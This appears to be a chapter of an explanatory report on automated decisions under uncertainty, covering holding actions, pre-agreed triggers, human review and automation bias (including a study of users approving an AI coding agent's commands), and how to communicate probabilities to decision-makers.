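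The first readings could not show how large the earthquake would become because the fault was still breaking, so the system underestimated the shaking around Tokyo. Waiting would have improved the estimate but used up the warning time closer to the source. Acting early also causes false alarms. In January 2018, the system treated two small, distant earthquakes as one large one, and phones around Tokyo sounded an alarm for shaking that never came. The false alarm frightened people and briefly stopped some trains.

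*Uncertainty, Data Quality, and Decision Thresholds* advises organisations to "pause when unsure", but in urgent cases a pause has consequences too. If a car's computer pauses, the car keeps moving towards an obstacle. An organisation has to decide what should happen during the pause, and it can do so in three ways.

### Holding actions

A holding action is a quick step that limits the damage and that a person can reverse after looking into the case, such as stopping a train or temporarily holding a suspicious transfer. In the payment example, the £8 cost of delay is what it costs to hold a transfer until a reviewer can see it.

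The trading firm Knight Capital needed a holding action on 1 August 2012. An engineer had copied new software to only seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending unwanted orders to the stock market. In about 45 minutes the firm made some four million trades in 154 stocks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission put the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

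Knight's staff had time to act, but they did not know what was wrong. The firm's software had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not set them up as alerts. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. Even without knowing the cause, the firm's rapidly growing holdings were reason enough to stop trading. An automatic trading limit could have stopped the losses while staff looked for the fault. A mistaken halt would have lost Knight some legitimate business.

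A holding action can resist a person's action without blocking it. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind. The car's computer could ignore the driver's steering, or it could stiffen the wheel but let the driver override it by pushing harder. The stiffer wheel gives less protection if the driver is wrong but does less harm if the computer has misread the traffic.

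A holding action works only if somebody follows it up. If no reviewer looks at a held transfer before the customer's deadline, the bank has effectively blocked it.

### Triggers agreed beforehand

People can also make the difficult judgement before an emergency, by agreeing which forecast or measurement will trigger which action, so that nobody has to debate during it whether the evidence is strong enough.

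Humanitarian agencies used this approach in Bangladesh in July 2020. They had agreed in advance that one flood forecast for the Jamuna river, up to 15 days ahead, would start the preparations and a second, up to five days ahead, would release the aid. When the forecasts reached the agreed levels, a United Nations emergency fund provided $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 families, in many cases before the flood peaked. The economists Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues later compared families who had received the money with similar families who had not, and found that the recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. The agencies did not choose the families at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

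A forecast five days ahead can be wrong, so the agreed level should reflect the cost of acting in vain. Suppose that a $53 payment prevents $100 of harm if there is a flood and does no good otherwise. The agencies gain $47 by paying before a flood and lose $53 by paying when none comes, so they should pay if the chance of a flood is above 53%. But a poor family can still use the money if there is no flood. If the payment is then worth $40 to them, the loss is only $13 and the threshold falls to about 22%. An organisation can often justify acting early at lower probabilities by choosing help that is useful either way.

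A trigger agreed on beforehand can still be a bad one. The Patriot's software contained preset criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, and the British inquiry found them too broad for the known threat from Iraq. The army could have tested the criteria on recordings of friendly flights and counted how many were misclassified as missiles. It also needed a way to narrow the criteria for a war in which nearly every aircraft was friendly.

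### Handing over when no time is left

In some decisions, a person has enough time at the start but not at the end. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analyses one such decision, in which an engine-failure alert comes on while an aircraft is accelerating for take-off. Below a speed called V1, the standard rule is to stop. From V1 onwards there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

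The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can cause similar symptoms. A jet at 150 knots covers about 77 metres of runway every second, so a pilot who hesitates just below V1 may start braking too late.

Inagaki compares the expected losses from each arrangement once an alert has come on, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or can't decide what to do. Inagaki concludes that the pilot should have authority far below V1, and that the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

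Pilots usually see the message "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki proposes showing "Go" or "Abort" instead, and proves that a change of this kind is necessary for the pilot to keep authority throughout. In later experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, however, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between the person and the computer did.

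Cars with automatic emergency braking also take over when little time is left. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels about 21 metres before touching the brake. Inagaki and Sheridan compare a system that only warns the driver with one that brakes. For a driver who has not reacted to a real hazard, the chances of preventing an accident are:

- with a warning: *P*(computer detects the hazard) × *P*(computer notices that the driver isn't braking) × *P*(driver responds in time)
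- with automatic braking: *P*(computer detects the hazard) × *P*(computer notices that the driver isn't braking)

Automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. But if the computer detects a hazard that isn't there, sudden braking is worse than an unnecessary warning, because the car behind may hit this one.

The less likely a driver is to react in time, the lower the chance of a hazard needed to justify automatic braking. In a made-up example, a crash costs £50,000 and unnecessary braking costs £150 more than an unnecessary warning. If there is enough time for 98% of drivers to respond to a warning, the car should brake by itself only if the chance of a real hazard is above 13%. If there is only enough time for 70% to respond, it should brake if the chance is above 1%.

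Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer can reduce false alarms by collecting data for longer before it acts. Waiting suits automatic braking better than a warning, because a warning is less useful the later it comes. A car can therefore warn early on weak evidence and brake later on stronger evidence.

Crash records support this use of automation. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reported that cars with warnings alone ran into the car in front 27% less often than similar cars with neither warnings nor automatic braking, and that cars with both did so 50% less often. False activations are a drawback, however. In 2022 the US road safety regulator began investigating about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking.

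The computer usually has to start the handover itself, because people are least able to delegate when they most need help. Inagaki cites an experiment in which tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to use it. One compromise is to give the person a short time to act or object. Inagaki describes a ground-collision system for combat aircraft that first warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond.

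A handover can also go wrong if the computer's actions conflict with the person's. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, in Japan, accidentally switched the autopilot to a mode for abandoning the landing. The pilot kept trying to descend without cancelling that mode correctly, while the autopilot applied more and more force to climb. The aircraft crashed, killing 264 people. Designers therefore have to make it obvious whether the person or the computer is in control, and give the person a simple way to take control back.

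## Choosing what the person does, and why review often fails

The bank's review band was calculated for a reviewer who misses 10% of frauds. Whether real clerks do that well depends partly on what the bank asks them to do. A clerk who investigates a transfer from scratch and one who clicks "approve" on a prepared decision attend to different things and make different mistakes.

### Six jobs for a reviewer

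| Job | Attention it takes | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| supplying or correcting inputs | brief, on a definite fact | the clerk records the fact wrongly, or shades it to get a preferred result |
| judging before seeing the output | full attention to every case | it is slow, and the clerk may cling to the first answer |
| judging with the output | full attention, plus a view of how far to trust the model | the clerk leans on the model too much or too little |
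| approving | a fresh check of each proposal, though nearly all are sound | the clerk approves from habit |
| vetoing | steady watching, with nothing to do most of the time | nobody looks before the time runs out |
| handling exceptions | sudden effort on a hard case | the clerk lacks background or recent practice |

Having a person supply inputs to a formula makes good use of their private information, because the formula weighs it the same way every time. The clerk who phones a customer only has to find out whether they are travelling. But a clerk who has already decided to release the transfer, and knows how each answer will affect the result, may record a vague reply as a yes.

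A veto can fail even when the person holding it has the strongest reason to use it. Under Robodebt, benefit recipients had something close to a veto because they could stop a debt by explaining their records, but most people in the 2015 pilots never made contact.

Giving staff only the exceptions leaves them with the hardest cases and the least practice, although it looks efficient when staff are scarce. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this drawback in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which includes taking over when the automation breaks down.

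### How accurate an aid has to be

Seeing a poor model's output can make a reviewer's judgements worse. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how accurate an aid must be to avoid this. They pooled 35 comparisons of how well people did a task with and without an imperfect aid, and scored each by whether the aid made a statistically significant difference, for better or worse. They then fitted a line relating the scores to the share of cases the aid got right. The line crossed zero at 70% (95% interval 63% to 77%), and below that point an aid was more likely to hurt than to help.

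Researchers and designers have quoted the 70% figure ever since, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted a minimum accuracy for software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft are likely to come too close. They measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of them from the earlier set. Their line crossed from harm to benefit at 65% accuracy, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate. The same research group ran both, using similar simulated flying tasks.

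Measured reliability also depends on what the analyst counts as a case. The controllers' software scored above 72% when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for all the pairs of aircraft it had rightly ignored, and below 39% when they gave it no credit for them. Similarly, if one in a thousand of a bank's payments is fraudulent, a model that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud.

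Later experiments have found that aids that are right 70% of the time can help people and less accurate ones can harm their performance, depending on the form of the aid. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults in images with an AI that was right 70% of the time. They worked faster and more accurately when the AI marked the suspicious area. When it didn't, they made about as many errors as they did unaided. The AI's mistakes may have done little damage because a marked area is quick to check.

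A useless aid can still slow people down. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had students sort shapes into circles and ellipses with suggestions that were right either 82% or 50% of the time. The students took longer to reach a correct answer with the 50% aid than with no aid, even though they would have lost nothing by ignoring it.

### More automation, worse failures

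The six jobs also differ in how much of the decision the software has made before the person gets involved. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when software handles more of the four stages from gathering information to carrying out the action, or when it leaves the person less to do within a stage.

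With more automation, people generally performed better and had less work while the software functioned, but they did worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Onnasch and colleagues measured the pattern with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. The degree of automation correlated at 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown. In experiments where the software went from analysing information to choosing the action, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. The −0.90 means that performance after a breakdown fell very consistently as automation increased, but it does not measure the size of the drop. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and most participants were students.

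Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the effect carries over to skilled work. In 2019 they reported a simulation in which trained nuclear plant crews followed test procedures with varying amounts of computer support. Crews with more support coped no worse when a valve failed to close. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested what happens when automation itself goes wrong, because the software guiding the crews kept working when the valve failed. They accept that the strength of the effect in real workplaces is an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning have wider reservations about using experimental data to predict how people will perform in reasonably complex systems.

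If the effect holds, an organisation has to weigh many small gains against a few large losses. Suppose a bank has clerks approve decisions prepared by software instead of deciding for themselves. This saves £1 per case when the software is right and costs an extra £200 when it is wrong. Approval is then better only if the software is wrong in fewer than about one case in 200.

### Status or recommendation

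Software can show a reviewer what it has found or recommend what to do about it. In their paper on the stages of automation, Parasuraman and colleagues describe a 1990 study by William Crocoll and Bruce Coury that compared the two in a simulated air-defence task. Some participants saw the software's identification of each aircraft, and others saw its advice on whether to engage. The two groups did about equally well when the software was right, but those who saw the advice did much worse than the others when it was wrong.

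Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, made the same comparison with pilots flying into icy conditions. Ice on the wings or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but the two need roughly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make things worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond.

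Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give the stall rates, with the two displays combined:

- no aid: 30%
- accurate aid: 18%
- inaccurate aid: 89%

At 70% reliability, these rates average out at about 39%, so the pilots would have stalled less often with no aid. The reliability at which an aid breaks even is

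(loss with wrong advice − loss without advice)/(loss with wrong advice − loss with right advice)

which here is (89 − 30)/(89 − 18), or about 83%. The required accuracy therefore depends on how much damage wrong advice does, and no single figure such as 70% can suit every task. The calculation assumes that pilots would respond to a more reliable aid in the same way. They would probably trust it more, and stall even more often when it was wrong.

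Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did the most harm with the command display and when pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. They suggest preferring status displays in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Unlike a pilot who is given an instruction, a pilot who sees "ice on tail" still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should.

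A recommendation also hides the value judgements behind it. A clerk who sees only "Block" on a transfer with a 3% fraud score may conclude that the transfer is probably fraudulent, when the reason for blocking it is the high cost of a refund. A clerk who sees "3% chance of fraud, new recipient" can combine the model's findings with what the customer says on the phone.

Status information has limits too. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises a command-and-control experiment in which software failures did more harm when the software advised on decisions than when it only supplied information, but at low reliability both kinds of support made people perform worse. Bragg and colleagues think commands may be better when a pilot must react at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions. Inagaki's "Go" or "Abort" display for take-off fits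 this exception.

### Why people miss rare errors

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies of people relying too much on machines, with a focus on healthcare. Decision aids usually improved performance overall, but wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. Workload, task complexity and time pressure all affected how much people over-relied on the aids.

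Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because someone with other work to do should spend less time checking a system that is nearly always right. Schuler and Yang, in *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, pooled eight studies of people who had a second task while an alarm system monitored for problems. When the share of true alarms was 10 percentage points higher, people acted on alarms without checking them about 8 points more often. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found that people checked more when the automation performed worse. So an organisation that improves its model can't expect its reviewers to go on checking as before.

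People miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they are looking for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If one in a thousand decisions is wrong, a clerk who approves 200 a day will come across about one error a week, and will seldom find out if they missed it.

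AI agents that ask for permission put their users in the same position. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether they are, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command.

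Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better.

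Reviewers would have to do much better for review to save money. A review is worth most at a score of 2%, but even there, a clerk who caught only 13.6% of frauds and never blocked a genuine transfer would save the bank an average of £2.67 per review. A £5 review would therefore lose money on average at every score, so the bank should have no review band.

Too many alarms can cause the opposite mistake. Ray and Wilson (2026) use "alert fatigue" to mean dismissing alerts because there are too many of them or they are irrelevant. A nurse who silences every alarm has stopped looking at individual cases, just like a clerk who approves everything.

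### Oversight on paper

Many governments require a person to oversee decisions made with algorithms. The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that these policies assume people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes, and that research gives little reason to believe they can. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and the supplier blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong. Green would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both the justification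 and the evidence to public review before they start.

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise their experiment in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. They asked 292 students at a Swiss technical university to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could take estimates from a statistical model or from other people. The estimates were almost identical, and the students knew both sources were equally accurate on average.

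Students were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its estimates (73%) than when they had to accept them unchanged (66%), but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they changed the estimate by less. A reviewer who behaves this way offers little protection against the worst mistakes.

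The students had no private information, though, because they saw only a short profile and could not find out more, whereas the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had heard the calls. A student choosing an estimate is also very different from a government buying a system. Green's argument remains strong where an agency cannot say what information its reviewers have that the model lacks. It does not show that every reviewer is useless, and Green's own remedy includes testing whether reviewers help.

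### What the remedies achieved

**An independent first judgement** stops the model's answer from influencing the reviewer's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. Together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3) if their misses are independent, but 20% if the AI misses everything that the researcher misses. Letting the researcher see the AI's answer first tends to make their mistakes more alike. To get the full gain, an organisation must also act when either of them raises an alarm, and so accept false alarms from both.

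In experiments, making a judgement before seeing an AI's advice has made people more independent but not always more accurate. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making 199 people think before they accepted an AI's advice about food, such as having them decide first or wait for the advice. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice was simply explained, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. An organisation may therefore do better to collect the reviewer's and the AI's answers separately and combine them with a fixed rule than to ask the reviewer to reconsider.

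Training helps most when people see the software fail. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it might be wrong. Even so, most participants checked too little, and the training did not stop everyone from accepting a false diagnosis.

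**Giving each reviewer fewer cases** is a less certain remedy. Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, but even near the start they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone would not have solved most of the problem. Experts may also tire less than these testers did. In English breast screening, two readers examine each batch of X-rays. In a trial of almost 1.2 million women, reported in 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had some second readers work through the batch in a different order, so that the two readers would be tired for different women. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the changed order and 0.87% without it.

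Reducing the number of cases people review should do more good if it also raises the share that contain errors. On the busy day described earlier, about 107 of the 4,900 transfers in the bank's review band were fraudulent. That is one in 46, more than three times the rate in any group the bank releases without a review. An organisation can also ask people to make fewer but larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. Some of those users will have changed their minds rather than found a mistake, but they are at least reading the plans, and they have more information than the software about what the work is for.

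**A real division of labour** gives the reviewer cases that the model has not already decided. Among the fact-checkers, this scored 2.6 points higher than giving people advice on every statement. The largest test so far is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every X-ray. In the trial, an AI sorted the X-rays by risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. The radiologists could also see the AI's scores and the areas it had marked.

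Results published in 2025 covered about 106,000 women, whom researchers had randomly assigned to the new or old arrangement. Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms barely rose, from 1.4% to 1.5% of women. The trial changed both who read each X-ray and what they saw, so it can't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Some of the extra cancers might also never have caused harm. But a radiologist still read every X-ray, so nobody had to catch the AI's mistakes by approving its decisions.

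## Reporting uncertainty to decision-makers in words and numbers

A radiologist or a bank clerk sees the model's output directly, but a minister or a company director usually learns about it from an analyst, in a page of text or a few minutes of conversation, and has no time to check the data behind it. The analyst has to decide which uncertainties to mention and how to express them.

### What the reader has to decide

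In a 2014 paper, *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty*, Baruch Fischhoff and Alex Davis argue that what to report depends on the reader's decision. A summary by their university, Carnegie Mellon, describes three kinds of decision. Readers may be waiting for a signal to act, such as whether to evacuate before a hurricane. They may be choosing among fixed options, such as medical treatments. Or they may want to learn how something works so that they can devise their own options.

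Someone waiting for a signal to act needs the probability of a precisely defined event. If a river threatens a town, the emergency manager needs to know the chance that it will pass a certain height by a certain hour. "Flooding is possible tonight" could mean anything from a wet car park to a flooded high street.

Someone choosing among fixed options needs to know the likely results of each one, on the same measures and over the same period. They also need to know the weaknesses of the studies behind those results. Fischhoff and Davis cite a trial in which households cut their electricity use by 2.7% during a month of weekly postcards that told them they were in a study. Other trials had reported effects no larger than that for real energy-saving programmes. A power company choosing between such programmes should be told about this weakness, which an ordinary margin of error would not include.

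An engineer designing flood defences needs to know how the river's height depends on rainfall, the tide and the drains, and which of these relationships is least certain. An analyst can find this out by varying each input over its plausible range and recording how much the forecast changes. A 30% chance of flooding, reported alone, gives the engineer little help with the design.

Readers often can't tell which uncertainties matter for a policy and which are academic details, as *Fostering trustworthy information* (2025) points out. The analyst should therefore make that distinction for them. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide for British government analysts, recommends opening with the two or three caveats that most affect the result and explaining what each means for the decision.

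### The British yardstick and confidence ratings

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes how British intelligence analysts report uncertainty in two parts. One is the probability that a statement is true, which they express in a fixed set of terms called the probability yardstick.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| remote chance | up to 5% |
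| highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look more exact than it is. The yardstick also discourages sentences such as "if X happened, then Y might follow", which sound like judgements but do not show how likely Y is.

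The other part is a rating of analytical confidence, high, moderate or low, which describes how sound and stable the basis for the probability is. Analysts consider the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where possible, how to reduce it.

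A probability and the confidence placed in it can vary separately. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. When five copies of a fraud model gave one payment scores ranging from 10% to 90%, the average was also 50%, but that figure deserved low confidence because a little more data could have changed it a lot.

### "Likely, with low confidence"

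The same terms are useful outside intelligence analysis. Suppose a forecaster tells a town's emergency manager that the river is likely to flood a warehouse tonight, with low confidence. The forecaster's best estimate is 65%. Moving the stock would cost £20,000, and a flood would ruin £50,000 of it, so moving it pays if the chance of a flood is above 40%.

The forecaster has low confidence because a gauge upstream has failed, and somebody could read the water level there by hand within two hours. The reading has a two-in-three chance of raising the probability of a flood to 90%, and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 15%. If the manager waits, they will move the stock in the 90% case, at a cost of £20,000, and leave it in the 15% case, at an average cost of £7,500. The average cost of waiting is about £15,800, compared with £20,000 for moving the stock at once. Waiting is therefore worthwhile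 if there is still time to move the stock afterwards and the delay costs less than about £4,200.

A manager told only that a flood was "likely" would move the stock immediately and never learn that a cheap check might make the move unnecessary. If told only that the forecaster had "low confidence", the manager would not know whether the estimate was 15% or 65%, and might assume a flood was improbable.

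Decision-makers can still use an estimate given with low confidence. If nobody can reach the gauge in time, 65% is still the best figure available, and the manager should move the stock. If every gauge were working and the uncertainty came only from unpredictable rain, the forecaster could give the same 65% with high confidence, and the manager would gain nothing by waiting for a reading.

### How readers interpret the words

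In a 1951 report, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had led the work, later asked them what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, so the agreed wording had hidden a wide disagreement about the probability.

Readers vary as much as writers in what they take probability terms to mean. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, showed 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart that linked suspects to an insurgent group. Each link carried a term such as "likely", and the participants, who had no key to the terms, estimated the probability that the suspect belonged to the group.

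Participants misjudged "remote chance" the most. It means 5% at most on the British yardstick, but the median answer was 30%, the same as for "unlikely" and higher than the 10% for "highly unlikely". Answers ranged from 5% to 65%. The median for "realistic possibility" was 60%, also well above its band. Participants interpreted "likely" and "highly likely" more accurately, with medians of 70% and 85%. They were reading English as a foreign language, but Dhami and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar disagreement among native speakers.

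Two other charts showed probability by the darkness or thickness of the lines, but estimates still varied widely. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates at each level averaged 64 percentage points for words, 56 for darkness and 53 for thickness, and the differences between the three formats could be due to chance. When the same link appeared twice in a chart, participants gave the same answer 84% of the time with words, 63% with darkness and 54% with thickness. The experiment did not test plain percentages.

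Adding numerical ranges to probability terms helps if each range appears in the text beside its term. Dhami and colleagues conclude from past research that assigning ranges to terms has been largely ineffective, because people find it hard to give up their own meanings. But in 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested several ways of showing 924 people the ranges that American intelligence agencies use. Without ranges, 32% of readers' interpretations matched the official meaning. With the range in brackets after the term, 66% did. Putting the ranges in a separate table, or in a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the term, made little difference. An analyst should therefore write "likely (55% to 75%)" every time, instead of relying on a key at the front of the report.

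If an analyst gives no number, readers may guess one from the tone. *Communicating Uncertainty* (Fischhoff, 2012) describes a survey, taken before a 2005 meeting about avian flu, that asked public-health and technology experts for the chance that the virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most of the health experts gave low figures, and the technology experts gave higher ones. Fischhoff suspects that the technology experts had noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed that the chance must be high, although even a small chance of a deadly pandemic is a good reason to worry.

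A band can also be too wide for the decision. The bank in the earlier example should release a transfer with a 0.5% chance of fraud and review one with a 3% chance, but both fall in the yardstick's "remote chance" band. When a mistake would have severe consequences, the threshold for action often lies in this lowest band, so the analyst needs to give a figure.

Numerical probabilities can be worth reporting even when they are based on judgement. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to bands like those that intelligence analysts use. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained information.

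### Whether candour costs trust

Officials often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only that figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures. Participants rated their trust in the number from 1 to 7. Across the three topics, the average was 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague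 sentence.

The table gives the average effects over all four online experiments, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and one of 0.5 medium.

| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| a vague statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Adding a single word such as "estimated" did not reduce readers' trust, but it did not make them think the number was uncertain either. On the BBC website, adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment figure of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain without measurably reducing trust. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to a range around those figures.

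Doubling or halving the range around an unemployment figure hardly changed how uncertain people thought the figure was, probably because they didn't know what counted as a wide range. An analyst should say whether a range is wide enough to affect the decision.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in a larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries in the spring of 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding the range, from 10% to 34%, lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and in its source by 0.12. In a second study of 2,309 people in the UK, ranges did not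 significantly reduce trust in current or forecast numbers of deaths.

Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust, so the argument for reporting it has to be that it improves decisions. It may also be appropriate for people to trust a number slightly less when its range is wide, since a wide range is a reason to rely on the number less. The participants in both projects were members of the public who had no decision to make, and a minister who has to act on a figure might react differently.

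### Whether it improves decisions

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested how uncertainty forecasts affect choices. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only the forecast low temperature. Others also saw the probability of freezing, or advice on whether to salt.

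People who saw the probability of freezing were more often right about whether salting the roads was worth the cost than people who saw only the temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. People who saw only the temperature became reluctant to act on the forecasts when they were less accurate. Seeing the probability reduced this reluctance.

In a made-up case, salting costs £1,000 and the penalty for not salting before a freeze is £6,000, so the manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above about 17%. If the forecast low is 2°C, the chance of freezing might still be 25%, but a manager who saw only the temperature might decide not to salt.

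*The use of uncertainty forecasts in complex decision tasks* (Joslyn and Grounds, 2015) extended this research to harder decisions and other kinds of weather. Grounds then asked whether everyone benefits equally in a dissertation, *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (2016). Grounds and Joslyn published the work in 2018 and reported that probabilities improved decisions for everyone except people with very poor number skills, and made no group's decisions worse. All of these studies come from one research group and used imaginary decisions, so they are weaker evidence about what a real road manager would do.

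Hearing about uncertainty can also lead people to delay a decision even when resolving the uncertainty would not change their choice. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, describes an experiment by Tversky and Shafir in which students considered buying a cheap holiday after an exam. More than half said they would buy it if they knew they had passed, and more than half if they knew they had failed. Among those who did not yet know their result, only about a third would buy it, and most would pay a small fee to postpone the decision. If an uncertainty makes no difference to the best choice, the analyst should say so.

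### Passing on an AI's findings to senior officials

Readers of an assessment that relies on AI may not know how to judge the error that AI can introduce. The British intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, asked the Alan Turing Institute to study this problem. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people, mostly analysts and other government staff. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a made-up election threat using invented output from an AI classifier.

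The officials questioned the AI's findings much more closely than they usually question other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but wanted support from sources they could understand before taking drastic action.

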